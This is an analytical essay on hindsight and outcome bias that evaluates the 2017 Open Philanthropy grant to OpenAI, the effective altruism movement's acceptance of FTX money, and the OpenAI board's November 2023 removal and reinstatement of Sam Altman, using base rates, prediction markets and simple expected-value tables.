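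Neither writer predicted that OpenAI would take on investors, or that its board would lose control of its chief executive. The closest warning at the time came from Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly. In *What Will It Take to Build a Virtuous AI?* (2015), he remarked that removing the financial incentive does not necessarily stop things going wrong, and he asked who would get to define a good outcome for humanity. Both points were worth raising with OpenAI in 2017, though Lin did not foresee that the financial incentive would come back.

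On the third test, the two critics' posts are a small sample of their record. Alexander was right about the importance of size and wrong, so far, about openness and the speed of the jump. Hoffman was broadly right about the race and the endorsement and wrong about which of his two possibilities was more likely, though he warned readers that his opinion might change a lot. Scoring them properly would require their other predictions from the same years, including warnings about projects that went well. Their agreement on openness also shouldn't count as two separate objections, because Hoffman refers readers to Alexander's essay and Bostrom's paper for that argument.

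### When nobody objects

If critics objected to 9 in 10 bad bets and 8 in 10 good ones, then 3 of the 30 bad bets and 14 of the 70 good ones drew no objection. A decision that drew no objection would have an 18% chance of being a bad bet, compared with 30% for all the decisions. A reviewer would then learn more from the absence of objections than from an objection, provided that people with doubts usually voice them.

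Many people in the AI safety community did not object at the time. In a 2024 argument on LessWrong, one participant wrote that the best way to tell whether OpenAI's failings were the default outcome would be to find people saying so at the time. The same person admitted that, as a newcomer in 2017, they wouldn't have tried hard to form or voice independent opinions outside a technical specialty, because respected members with more experience seemed likely to know far better and to have subtle reasons they had no time to explain.

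More established people also deferred. Alexander wrote that he would not question the decisions of people "smarter and better informed than I am". One of Hoffman's critics, who blogs as Aceso Under Glass, disclosed that she was a friend of Dario Amodei and had outsourced her opinion on AI risk to him since before he joined OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also relied on Amodei's advice, so its view and hers were not fully independent.

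Hoffman reported that none of the many people he had talked to in the AI risk community would say, as their own opinion, that OpenAI as conceived was a good idea. A LessWrong reader thanked him for writing what many were presumably thinking privately. If these accounts are accurate, Open Philanthropy could have learned of the doubts before March 2017 by asking, although people may have spoken more freely to a blogger than to the field's largest funder.

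If deference suppressed half of all objections, 55% of bad bets and 60% of good ones would meet no objection. The absence of objections would then lower the chance that a bet was bad only from 30% to 28%. In a community where people defer this much, a lack of public criticism is almost no defence of a decision.

The newcomer of 2017 has since concluded that everyone should voice opinions constantly, so that they can later point to a record of them. If everyone did, silence would become more informative again. But if people object to everything to have a record, they will also object to more of the good bets, and a reviewer will have to rely even more on the predictions in each objection.

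Another participant in the 2024 argument claimed to have publicly opposed working inside AI laboratories since 2018, and offered to find the old comments. Those comments would be good evidence of what was foreseeable from 2018 onwards, but Open Philanthropy made the grant a year earlier. For that decision, the most useful missing documents are Open Philanthropy's notes from its conversations with safety organisations before March 2017, which would show whether people who kept quiet in public had objected in private.

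## Accepting FTX money in 2022 and how likely its collapse looked

People who distrusted Sam Bankman-Fried mostly raised their doubts privately with a few leaders of the effective altruism movement, whereas critics of the OpenAI grant published their objections. Most of those who accepted his money in 2022 therefore knew much less about him than the people who vouched for him did. There is no single answer to whether "the community" should have taken FTX's money, because people made different choices based on different information.

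### The fund and its end

In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues said they planned to give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle give $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, ran the fund. His team included Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who had co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and had known Bankman-Fried since 2013.

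Four months later, *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them and about $20 million, or 15% of the money.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | $5 million | Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell University | $1.5 million | Theoretical research on alignment |
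| ML Safety Scholars | Up to $490,000 | A nine-week summer course for up to 100 students |
| AI Impacts | Up to $250,000 | A repeat of a 2016 survey of AI researchers |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $50,000 | Prizes for detecting hidden behaviour in neural networks |
| Thomas Kwa | $37,500 | Individual research on AI safety |

Sixty of the 76 AI grants came through "regranting", in which the fund gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars and let them recommend recipients. Staff screened each recommendation for harms and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. A student who received $20,000 this way had probably never dealt with anyone at FTX.

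TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (March 2023) reports that the Future Fund gave more than $160 million in under nine months. *Future Fund*, a page on the effective altruism wiki, gives a total of about $100 million, perhaps because the fund never paid out some of what it had promised.

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published a leaked balance sheet from Alameda Research, the trading firm that Bankman-Fried had co-founded before FTX. Customers rushed to withdraw from FTX, which could not pay because it had passed their deposits to Alameda. More than $8 billion of customers' money was missing. On 10 November the Future Fund's staff resigned in an open letter (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told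 grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Money already received was also at risk, because a bankruptcy estate can try to recover past payments for creditors. In 2023, Effective Ventures, CEA's parent organisation, agreed to pay the FTX estate $26.8 million. According to *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*, all of that money came either from FTX or from donors who knew it was for the settlement. The estate also sold FTX's stake in Anthropic, which helped to repay customers, but that recovery is not evidence of how wise it was to trust Bankman-Fried in 2022.

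### Three decisions with different thresholds

A researcher who took a grant, a leader who praised Bankman-Fried in public and a charity that hired staff on the strength of his promises were making separate bets. Let G be what someone gains from a bet if the donor survives, C what they lose if he fails, and p the chance that he fails. The expected value is

(1 − p) × G − p × C

This is positive as long as p is below G ÷ (G + C). The table uses invented amounts in arbitrary units.

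| Decision | Gain if the donor survives | Cost if he fails | Pays if the chance of failure is below | Expected value at 1% | At 5% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a grant | 100 | 400 | 20% | 95 | 75 | 25 |
| Building plans around the donor | 20 | 180 | 10% | 18 | 10 | −10 |
| Praising him in public | 10 | 300 | 3.2% | 6.9 | −5.5 | −36.5 |

A grant is valuable because it funds work that might not happen otherwise. If the donor fails, the recipient may have to abandon projects, face demands for repayment and suffer some embarrassment. An organisation that builds its plans around one donor hires faster than a cautious one would, and gains only the extra growth. Praising the donor gains little, since the money often comes without it, and can do great damage if the donor turns out to be a fraud. At a 5% chance of failure, taking the grant is worth the risk but praising the donor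 is not.

Some people in the movement doubt that anyone can take the money without praising the donor. After the collapse, one member argued for accepting money from almost anybody, even an old mafia boss who wants to buy malaria nets, while denying the donor any standing in the community. Another replied that a large donor gains standing anyway, because podcasters interview him and some members flatter him in the hope of funding. If recipients had to praise the donor to get a grant, they should treat accepting the money and praising him as a single bet. That bet has a gain of 110 and a loss of 700, so it is worth taking only if the chance of failure is below 14%. But the fund's June update mentions no such condition, and most of its recipients were too obscure for their praise to matter.

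Praise can also harm other people, including customers who deposit their savings because a respected philosopher vouches for the owner. Someone who counts only a personal loss of 50 would consider praise worthwhile up to a 17% chance of failure (10 ÷ 60). They would praise too readily, even if they estimated the risk accurately.

### How likely a collapse looked

The best-known base rate for crypto exchange failures dates from 2013, when Tyler Moore and Nicolas Christin examined 40 Bitcoin exchanges that had opened over the previous three years. They found that 18 had closed, often wiping out customers' balances. Since none had been open for more than about three years, a constant closure rate would have to be at least 18% a year (1 − 0.55^(1/3)) to produce that result.

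That figure is too high for FTX. Moore and Christin also found that busier exchanges were less likely to close, and FTX was one of the largest in the world by 2022. But Mt. Gox, once the largest Bitcoin exchange, still went bankrupt in 2014 after losing its customers' coins. CEA also had direct experience of the industry's legal risks. According to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022), the American authorities charged another CEA donor, Ben Delo, with failing to set up adequate checks against money laundering at the exchange he co-founded. That was far less serious than taking customers' deposits, but it happened before the Future Fund existed.

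About 40 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were more optimistic about FTX. In early 2022, they gave a 1% chance that the exchange would default on any customer funds that year. This forecast is the best evidence of how the risk looked at the time, because it has a number and a date. But it covers only one year, and a default years later could still embarrass someone who had publicly praised FTX. If the yearly risk stayed at 1%, the chance of a default within three years would be about 3%, which is almost enough to make public praise a bad bet.

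After the collapse, people in the movement suggested rates of 5% to 10% for fraud and up to 30% for the failure of crypto exchanges. Hindsight bias inflates such estimates, so they are weak evidence of what those people would have said before. In early 2022, a careful outsider could have defended any estimate from about 1% to 10% for the chance that FTX would collapse in the following year. On the illustrative numbers, a grant was worth taking at any probability in that range.

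### What people knew about Bankman-Fried

Many of the warning signs that people cited after the collapse were already public. FTX was a crypto business based in the Bahamas, its founders were young, and it claimed enormous profits. These things were also true of firms that did not steal from customers, or would have been true of any very successful young exchange, so they justified scrutiny more than suspicion of fraud.

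In August 2022, a small-time crypto trader raised a more specific doubt, messaging a friend in the movement that Bankman-Fried seemed "a bit evil" and that FTX and Alameda were barely separate. That lack of separation mattered greatly three months later. But the trader kept using FTX and lost most of his savings, so he evidently did not expect it to collapse.

The people who had worked with Bankman-Fried had much stronger evidence. He started Alameda in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA, and staffed it mainly with effective altruists who wanted to earn money for charity. In April 2018 four executives confronted him, offered to buy him out and threatened to leave if he didn't accept. He refused, and they resigned, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

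In a document they prepared for the meeting, which TIME saw, the executives accused Bankman-Fried of "misreporting numbers", dismissing calls for better accounting and failing to tell investors about poor results. They also wrote, "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". Naia Bouscal, a software engineer who left at that time, told the magazine that the firm did not know how much money it had, and that Bankman-Fried pooled the firm's own capital with its trading capital.

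Former colleagues remember the period differently. In the discussion under the Future Fund's resignation letter, another person who had left in 2018 disputed parts of a hostile summary of events and wrote that there was "no elaborate conspiracy". Bouscal replied that the summary overstated the dispute over ownership but was not fundamentally wrong. She admitted that her opinion of Bankman-Fried had been among the most negative in the firm and that she had noticed no red flags when she first met him. She wrote that events had clearly vindicated her, which is partly an argument from the outcome. The document and the resignations are better evidence because they date from 2018.

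According to TIME, Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. TIME relied on emails and documents from the time and on interviews with people who knew of the conversations, most of them anonymous. In one email, someone complained that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Semafor, citing one unnamed person, reported that CEA's trustees considered allegations about Alameda in 2018 and took no action. Bankman-Fried left the board of CEA's American arm in 2019.

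These warnings meet the tests for an old objection fairly well. They described poor accounting, mixed funds and dishonesty, all of which contributed to FTX's collapse, and they reached the leaders years before the Future Fund began. But nobody warned of a specific crime, and none of the former employees who spoke to TIME said they had foreseen a fraud on this scale. Prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019, so there was no theft from FTX customers to report in April 2018.

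How much the warnings should have counted depends on how often honest founders face similar accusations. Start-up partners often fall out over control and money, and a senior member of the movement said that Mac Aulay's time at CEA had left some leaders distrustful of her. But an entire management team much less often accuses the chief executive of lying to investors and then leaves with half the staff. Suppose such a walkout is five times as likely at a firm whose founder will later bring it down as at one whose founder won't.

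| Estimated chance of collapse before hearing the warnings | Chance afterwards, with a likelihood ratio of 5 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 21% |

If the initial probability of collapse is the Metaculus figure, someone who had heard the warnings could still have accepted a grant but should have stopped praising Bankman-Fried. If it is 5%, even accepting a grant becomes slightly unattractive. A defender could argue for a smaller ratio. A ratio of 2 would raise an initial 1% to only 2%, and praise would still be worthwhile. From 1%, the ratio has to exceed 3.3 before praise is no longer worthwhile.

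MacAskill kept praising Bankman-Fried. In a 2022 podcast he described himself as "remarkably aligned with Sam". When Elon Musk, then trying to buy Twitter, texted to ask whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied "Very much so!" After the collapse, one member of the movement wrote that he had planned to challenge Bankman-Fried about his reputation for dishonesty in a public debate, and that some leaders had asked him not to because it might damage the movement's image.

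The best defence of MacAskill is that he had heard two sides of a bitter dispute, knew one of the parties well and had no evidence of a crime. Professional investors had since put large sums into FTX, which seemed to confirm that Bankman-Fried could run a company. But FTX's growth was poor evidence about his honesty, and anyone who discounted the 2018 warnings because FTX later flourished was also judging by the outcome. MacAskill declined to answer TIME's questions, citing an investigation then under way, so his reasons at the time are uncertain. The praise is still the hardest of the three decisions to defend, and it would have been a mistake even if FTX had survived.

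### Whether investors' failure excuses the movement

Soon after the collapse, Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist whose work may have been partly funded by FTX, rejected the common claim that FTX was obviously a fraud from the start. FTX had raised about $2 billion from outside investors, including roughly $200 million from the venture capital firm Sequoia and $100 million each from SoftBank and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. If investors with so much money at stake missed the fraud, a small charity could hardly be expected to spot it.

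Kaufman accepted some of this argument but thought it excused the movement too readily, because the movement had more to lose than Sequoia did. Sequoia makes many risky investments and can afford to lose one completely. The Future Fund was probably the movement's second-largest source of money, after Open Philanthropy, and many organisations depended on the funding it had promised. The movement had also tied its reputation to Bankman-Fried, and damage to a reputation can be far worse than the loss of one investment.

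Critics of Kaufman's reply pointed out that having more at stake doesn't give anyone more information. Traders who kept their capital on FTX and employees who had invested their life savings in the company had strong reasons to look for trouble, but most of them missed it too. Grant recipients had no right to inspect FTX's accounts.

That objection is right about prediction, but the stakes do affect how much checking is worth paying for. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a donor is a fraud, and an inquiry has a 20% chance of finding out in time. The inquiry then prevents the loss 1% of the time, so it is worth 4 to someone who stands to lose 400 and 1 to someone who stands to lose 100. If it costs 2, only the first should pay for it. Kaufman noted that some members of the movement evaluated companies professionally, and that the movement could also have hired an outside firm. He thought nobody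 had done so partly because the movement is a loose collection of organisations and the job belonged to no one. He was not sure that more vetting would have prevented the fraud.

The movement's leaders also had a detailed account of the 2018 walkout from the people who had walked out, which investors probably lacked. They needed only to take seriously what former colleagues had told them about a man they knew, which did not require reading a balance sheet better than Sequoia. Few grantees had heard this account, so investors' failure excuses an ordinary recipient much better than it excuses the leaders.

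### Planning for a donor's failure

A charity can prepare for losing a donor without suspecting him of fraud. One participant in the arguments after the collapse compared this to wearing a seat belt without expecting a crash. The relevant probability for planning is the chance that the money stops for any reason, including a fall in crypto prices, a lawsuit or a change of mind. That chance is always at least as high as the chance of fraud, and it was much higher for a fortune held mostly in one man's crypto businesses. If it was 15%, building plans around Bankman-Fried's money was a bad bet on the illustrative numbers, even for someone certain of his honesty.

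The size of the dependence was also known before the collapse. By then, *FTX Future Fund and longtermism* had projected annual spending on causes meant to protect the long-term future, assuming about $200 million from Open Philanthropy and about $40 million from other donors. An extra $100 million from the Future Fund, which was less than a year old, would be 29% of the total (100 ÷ 340).

Some precautions were easy to take. A grantee could have asked for payment before hiring, kept several months of costs in reserve, or offered only the jobs that money already received could cover. Leaders could have asked Bankman-Fried to transfer money irrevocably to an independent foundation before anyone relied on it. Open Philanthropy's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, have a foundation whose public tax filings show how much they have committed to charity, whereas most of Bankman-Fried's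 wealth remained in his companies.

Preparing for a donor's disgrace is awkward. A lawyer's memo on what to do if FTX turned out to be fraudulent might have offended Bankman-Fried, and would have looked terrible if it had leaked. A policy that covers every large donor avoids singling anyone out. According to Semafor, CEA had already said, after the charges against Delo, that it was developing a due diligence policy for all donors and that an outside firm would research anyone giving more than $20,000 a year. That firm's file on Bankman-Fried, if it ever made one, would be the most useful document for judging CEA's conduct.

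### What the inquiries examined

Effective Ventures commissioned an investigation from the law firm Mintz, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures published this conclusion but not the full report. Halperin (2023), of Mintz, added that the three insiders who testified against Bankman-Fried had sworn that only they and he knew of the fraud. These findings are strong evidence that the movement's leaders were not accomplices, but they have almost no bearing on whether the leaders should have trusted him, because people can ignore good warnings about someone's character without knowing that he is committing a crime.

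The Charity Commission, the British regulator, examined Effective Ventures' British charity in its *Charity Inquiry* (2024), which covered the risk to the charity's assets, the trustees' legal duty to protect them, and how the trustees governed the charity. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted 'diligently' after FTX collapse* reports that the charity had told the regulator that one trustee was the chief executive of the FTX Foundation, which housed the Future Fund, and another was an unpaid adviser to the fund. These roles created perceived conflicts of interest, but the inquiry found no evidence of improper conduct, according to Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024). The Charity Commission was satisfied that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity and had resolved the conflicts. Its praise was for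 what they did after FTX failed and did not extend to their earlier decision to rely on Bankman-Fried.

Effective Ventures later described its reforms in the post *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*. Its author said the post was not a complete account of the lessons from FTX.

Neither inquiry published an account of who had heard the warnings in 2018 and 2019, how they had weighed them, or what checks anyone made before the Future Fund launched. One source told TIME that CEA had investigated its relationship with Alameda in 2019, and that MacAskill had conducted part of that investigation. If a written report exists, it would show what he believed about Bankman-Fried three years before vouching for him to Musk. Without it, a reviewer must reconstruct his reasoning from a few leaked emails and the memories of people who had fallen out with Bankman-Fried.

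## The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman and its reversal

In 2018, leaders of the effective altruism movement heard private complaints about Sam Bankman-Fried's honesty but continued to trust him. In November 2023, a year after FTX failed, four OpenAI directors dismissed Sam Altman, acting on private complaints about his honesty, and he was reinstated within five days. One of the four, Helen Toner, had joined the board around the time Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky left it.

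### From Friday to Tuesday

Around noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, Altman learned on a video call that the board had fired him. The other directors who voted against him were Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

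By Saturday Altman was discussing a return, as Clark, Mascarenhas and Gardizy reported in *If Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI, Board Will Go*. Major investors were also pressing the board to reverse its decision. The talks failed on Sunday, and the board hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there.

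On Monday, 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Late on Tuesday, according to Good Morning America's *4 days from fired to re-hired* (2023), OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman did not get his board seat back at that point, and he accepted an investigation.

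### One result, three questions

A reviewer has to judge separately whether the directors had cause to remove Altman, whether they did it sensibly, and whether it was right to reinstate him. Someone can consistently think that he deserved dismissal, that the directors handled it badly, and that by Tuesday taking him back was the least harmful choice left.

After the reversal, many people gave the same answer to all three questions. Every's *The King Is Back in the Castle* (2023), an essay published the following day, opens with "If you come at the king, you best not miss." Kalshi's *But can they predict which board members will survive the coming purge*, a promotional article by a company that runs betting markets on news events, uses the same saying. By that standard, the directors would have been right to remove Altman, on the same evidence, if the staff had not threatened to quit.

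Coverage of the law firm's review, published in March 2024, also conflated the three questions. The firm found that the directors acted within their discretion and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reported this as a finding that the board should not have fired him. According to the published summary, however, the dismissal was permissible but not required.

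Judgments made before the reversal are more useful because their writers did not know who would win. In an effective altruism forum thread from that weekend, *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, one commenter called the board's behaviour "grossly unprofessional" and pointed out that Altman could easily start a rival company, or return by forcing the directors out. Shear, whom the board had just hired, wrote that it had handled the process and communications "very badly". On Monday the journalist Casey Newton argued in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* that the board had "overplayed its hand", though he thought its worries about Altman's outside ventures were reasonable. These criticisms of the board's method therefore don't depend on knowing that Altman came back. Newton also claimed that the board could never have won, but this is less secure because he had already seen the staff's letter.

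### What the directors knew

In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) explained that a committee made up of Taylor and Summers had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI then published a summary of a few paragraphs. According to the summary, the directors dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust between them and him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of OpenAI's work, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. The summary also states that the directors' announcement of 17 November accurately gave their reasons. Taylor told reporters that the board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

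If the announcement gave the directors' real reasons, they believed that Altman had not been candid. WilmerHale's summary does not establish whether they were right, but it is evidence against the theory, popular at the time, that a research breakthrough had alarmed them.

The review has limits. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI never released a full report. A commenter under *OpenAI Facts from a Weekend* complained that the lawyers had looked only at the firing, and also reported hearing that the lawyers did not promise witnesses confidentiality. The summary is more persuasive where it favours the old directors than where it favours Altman, because the new board had little reason to flatter the old directors.

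In a May 2024 podcast, Toner said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. Her examples included that he had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. She also said that in October 2023 two executives had brought the board screenshots, saying they couldn't trust him and describing "psychological abuse". Toner had lost her seat and had a reputation to defend, and she said the executives had since tried to take back their statements. But in his reply, Taylor cited the review and the staff's support for Altman without disputing her examples.

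Toner's complaint about safety procedures can be reconciled with WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not the reason for the removal. The directors may have objected to receiving false information without objecting to the safety of any particular product.

The most detailed account came in 2025 from Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, usually known as Zvi, went through it in *OpenAI #12*. These are among the episodes Hagey reported:

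- Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner checked and found that it had approved one.
- He told Murati that the legal department had exempted a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from that panel's review. OpenAI's top lawyer denied saying so.
- Murati complained about his management. He responded by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she agreed not to share her feedback with the board.
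- He told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board over an academic paper she had written. McCauley had said no such thing.

Sutskever collected dozens of examples like these, many supported by screenshots from Murati's messages. *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that he and others had compiled about 70 pages at the board's request. *An OA update*, a comment on that month's reporting, says Sutskever's lawyer had stated in 2024 that his client did not approach the board about Altman. Both statements can be true if the directors approached him.

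The story about McCauley is the most serious of these, because Toner's removal would have changed who controlled the board. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, and the remaining six were split between Altman, Brockman and Sutskever on one side and Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo on the other. Without Toner, Altman's side could have appointed new directors. A person familiar with Altman's view told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but had not tried to manipulate the board.

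Zvi concludes that either the board had a duty to fire Altman or its members are lying about what happened. But a director could believe every item on the list and still prefer a reprimand, or a rule that executives report to the board directly. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the problems weren't serious enough for dismissal, but that this wasn't obvious and the directors' choice was not so unreasonable. His reading is more defensible than Zvi's and agrees with WilmerHale's. If the reported facts are accurate, the directors had cause to dismiss Altman, though they could reasonably have chosen something milder. Alexander's comparison with FTX is another reason to give them some credit.

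### Which later evidence counts

Most of what has come out since 2023 concerns facts the directors already had, so it counts in full under the rule for later evidence. Other facts came too late to affect the decision, or there is no sign that the directors knew them.

| Evidence | Position in November 2023 | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| The safety approvals and the story about McCauley | The directors had found out by checking and comparing notes | In full on whether there was cause, if the reports are accurate |
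| Murati's complaints and Sutskever's file | The directors had them | In full on whether there was cause, less any part that its source has withdrawn |
| The staff's loyalty to Altman | It existed, and the directors could have partly gauged it | Against the method |
| Exit agreements that let OpenAI cancel leavers' equity, exposed in May 2024 | They existed, with no sign that the directors knew | Not for the decision, unless documents show that they knew |
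| Departures of safety researchers in 2024, and OpenAI's $852 billion valuation | Still to come | Not at all |

Altman's supporters and critics both show outcome bias when they judge the board's decision to remove him. Supporters point to OpenAI's later growth, and critics point to the researchers who later left. The board could not have known about either when it voted on 17 November 2023.

Witnesses gave sworn accounts of the dismissal at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026, and AP reports that Toner and McCauley both testified about the decision. Like the other testimony, theirs needs support from messages written at the time, especially since they lost their seats because of the dismissal. Musk had an interest in making the dismissal look justified, because he argued that the directors had noticed the same deception he was complaining about, while OpenAI had an interest in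 making it look unjustified.

Musk had asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board, but he lost because he had brought his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late. The advisory jury reached that finding on 18 May 2026, and the judge accepted it. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Altman had misled the directors in 2023 or whether they were right to dismiss him.

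### Whether the removal could have worked

Defenders of the board often argue that it took a reasonable gamble and lost, and cite prediction markets as evidence. In these markets people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 10 cents on the dollar implies a chance of roughly 10%. (Manifold uses play money.)

| Time | Market | Chance of Altman's return |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 18 November | Manifold | "Probably not" within a year |
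| Later that weekend, during the talks | Manifold | 50% |
| Sunday night, after news of Shear's appointment | Polymarket | 10% |
| Monday, around midday | Polymarket | 18% |
| Monday afternoon | Polymarket | 48–53% |
| Monday evening to Tuesday morning | Kalshi | About 60% |
| Tuesday | Polymarket | 55% |
| Tuesday, at the close before the announcement | Kalshi | 76% |

beza1e1, in *Yesterday OpenAI fired its CEO*, recorded Saturday's prices, and a commenter in the forum thread quoted the 50%. The Polymarket prices come from two reports, CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023) and CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023).

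These prices are evidence against the idea that Altman's return was inevitable. In an example of hindsight bias, Kalshi later described it as "a foregone conclusion" for its traders, but a price of 60 cents implies a 40% chance that he would not return, and Polymarket's traders had put his chances at 10% only a day before.

The prices are weaker evidence that the directors could have succeeded. The markets were small. Struct's *Sam back as CEO of OpenAI*, a record of the Polymarket contract, shows 225 traders and about $367,000 in total volume. The traders were outsiders who didn't know the directors' reasons, and they were pricing events after the dismissal.

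A bet against Altman's return would also have paid out if he had stayed away and OpenAI had collapsed. The directors needed him to stay away and most of the staff to remain. If r is the chance that he returns and s is the chance that OpenAI keeps its staff if he doesn't, then

chance of success = (1 − r) × s

Suppose s is 50%, an invented figure that may be too high given the letter. The chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% at Sunday night's price, 25% at the weekend price of 50%, and 20% at Kalshi's 60%. A gamble with a 45% chance is worth taking if success would do at least 1.2 times as much good as failure would do harm (0.55 ÷ 0.45). With a 20% chance, success would have to do at least four times as much. Directors who believed they were about to lose control of a leading AI laboratory could defend taking the gamble even at 20%.

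The directors seem to have thought their odds were better. TIME magazine, quoted in *OpenAI Facts from a Weekend*, reported that they foresaw pressure from investors and the press but misjudged the reaction inside the company, partly because senior leaders had brought them complaints about Altman. Those complaints were a reason to hope for support from a few executives, but they were little evidence of how the other 700 or so employees would react.

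So the removal had a real chance of success. This defends the decision to remove Altman, but not how the directors carried it out. Judging that requires estimating how much they could easily have raised the chance of success by preparing better.

### The case against the method

The most damaging criticism of the directors is that they never explained their decision. Their announcement gave no examples. By Saturday OpenAI's chief operating officer had told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with financial, business, safety or security practices. Newton thought the board's silence had made Altman the hero of the story. In *OpenAI Facts from a Weekend*, one commenter observed that opinion shifted towards the board whenever a plausible account of its reasons appeared.

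The best defense of the directors' silence is that they were protecting their sources. According to Zvi's reading of Hagey, they stayed quiet largely to shield Murati. But they did not tell Murati why they had fired Altman, even while asking her to run the company. And some of their strongest evidence did not come from her. They had discovered the story about McCauley by comparing notes, and Toner had checked the safety approvals herself, so they could have told the staff about both without exposing anyone. The directors reportedly cited legal reasons for their silence. A lawyer's written warning about defamation, if one exists, would be a better excuse than the need to protect Murati.

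Critics also object that nobody had prepared the staff or investors. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not anticipated that it would destabilise the company. But before they voted, they could have known that a share sale valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion was under way, and that employees who hoped to sell had an obvious reason to back whoever seemed likely to save the sale.

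Toner answers that Altman would have fought the board if he had heard of the plan. The directors had a majority of four to two only because Sutskever had changed sides, and they might have lost it if he had wavered. One reader objected that four votes protected Toner from removal, so the board had no need to hurry. Another replied that Altman would have avoided an open vote and pressed her to leave some other way. After the firing, Altman soon had a communications consultant and the chief executive of Airbnb helping him. This is fair evidence that the fear of a counterattack was well founded, because he already had those connections on the Friday he was fired.

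But the fear of a counterattack justifies only the secrecy before the vote. Directors who expected Altman to fight his removal should have had a statement of their reasons ready for when he did. By Toner's account, they had considered dismissing him for more than a month and nothing had leaked, so they had time to draft one.

Another criticism is that the directors could have removed Altman from the board and left him as chief executive. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director without warning. A commenter on one of Mowshowitz's posts argued that Altman would then still have had a job to lose, that resigning over a board seat would have looked disloyal, and that any later sabotage would have given the directors stronger grounds for dismissal. But Toner described Altman as the board's main source of information about the company, so if he had been misleading the directors,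 he could have kept doing so as chief executive. Nobody knows whether this milder step would have worked, and it appeals partly because the dismissal failed. Still, the directors should have considered it before dismissing him, along with suspending him while they investigated.

### Taking him back

By Tuesday 21 November the directors had two options left. They could keep Shear and risk losing nearly the whole staff to Microsoft, where OpenAI's non-profit board would have had no authority over them, or they could make a deal with Altman. A merger with Anthropic was no longer possible, because Dario Amodei had turned it down.

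Some of the 745 signatories may have been bluffing. Toner later said that employees had believed OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that many feared retaliation if they didn't support him. But Microsoft had publicly promised them jobs, so the directors could not safely assume they would stay. Reinstating Altman was reasonable given what the directors knew that day, even if dismissing him four days earlier had been reasonable too.

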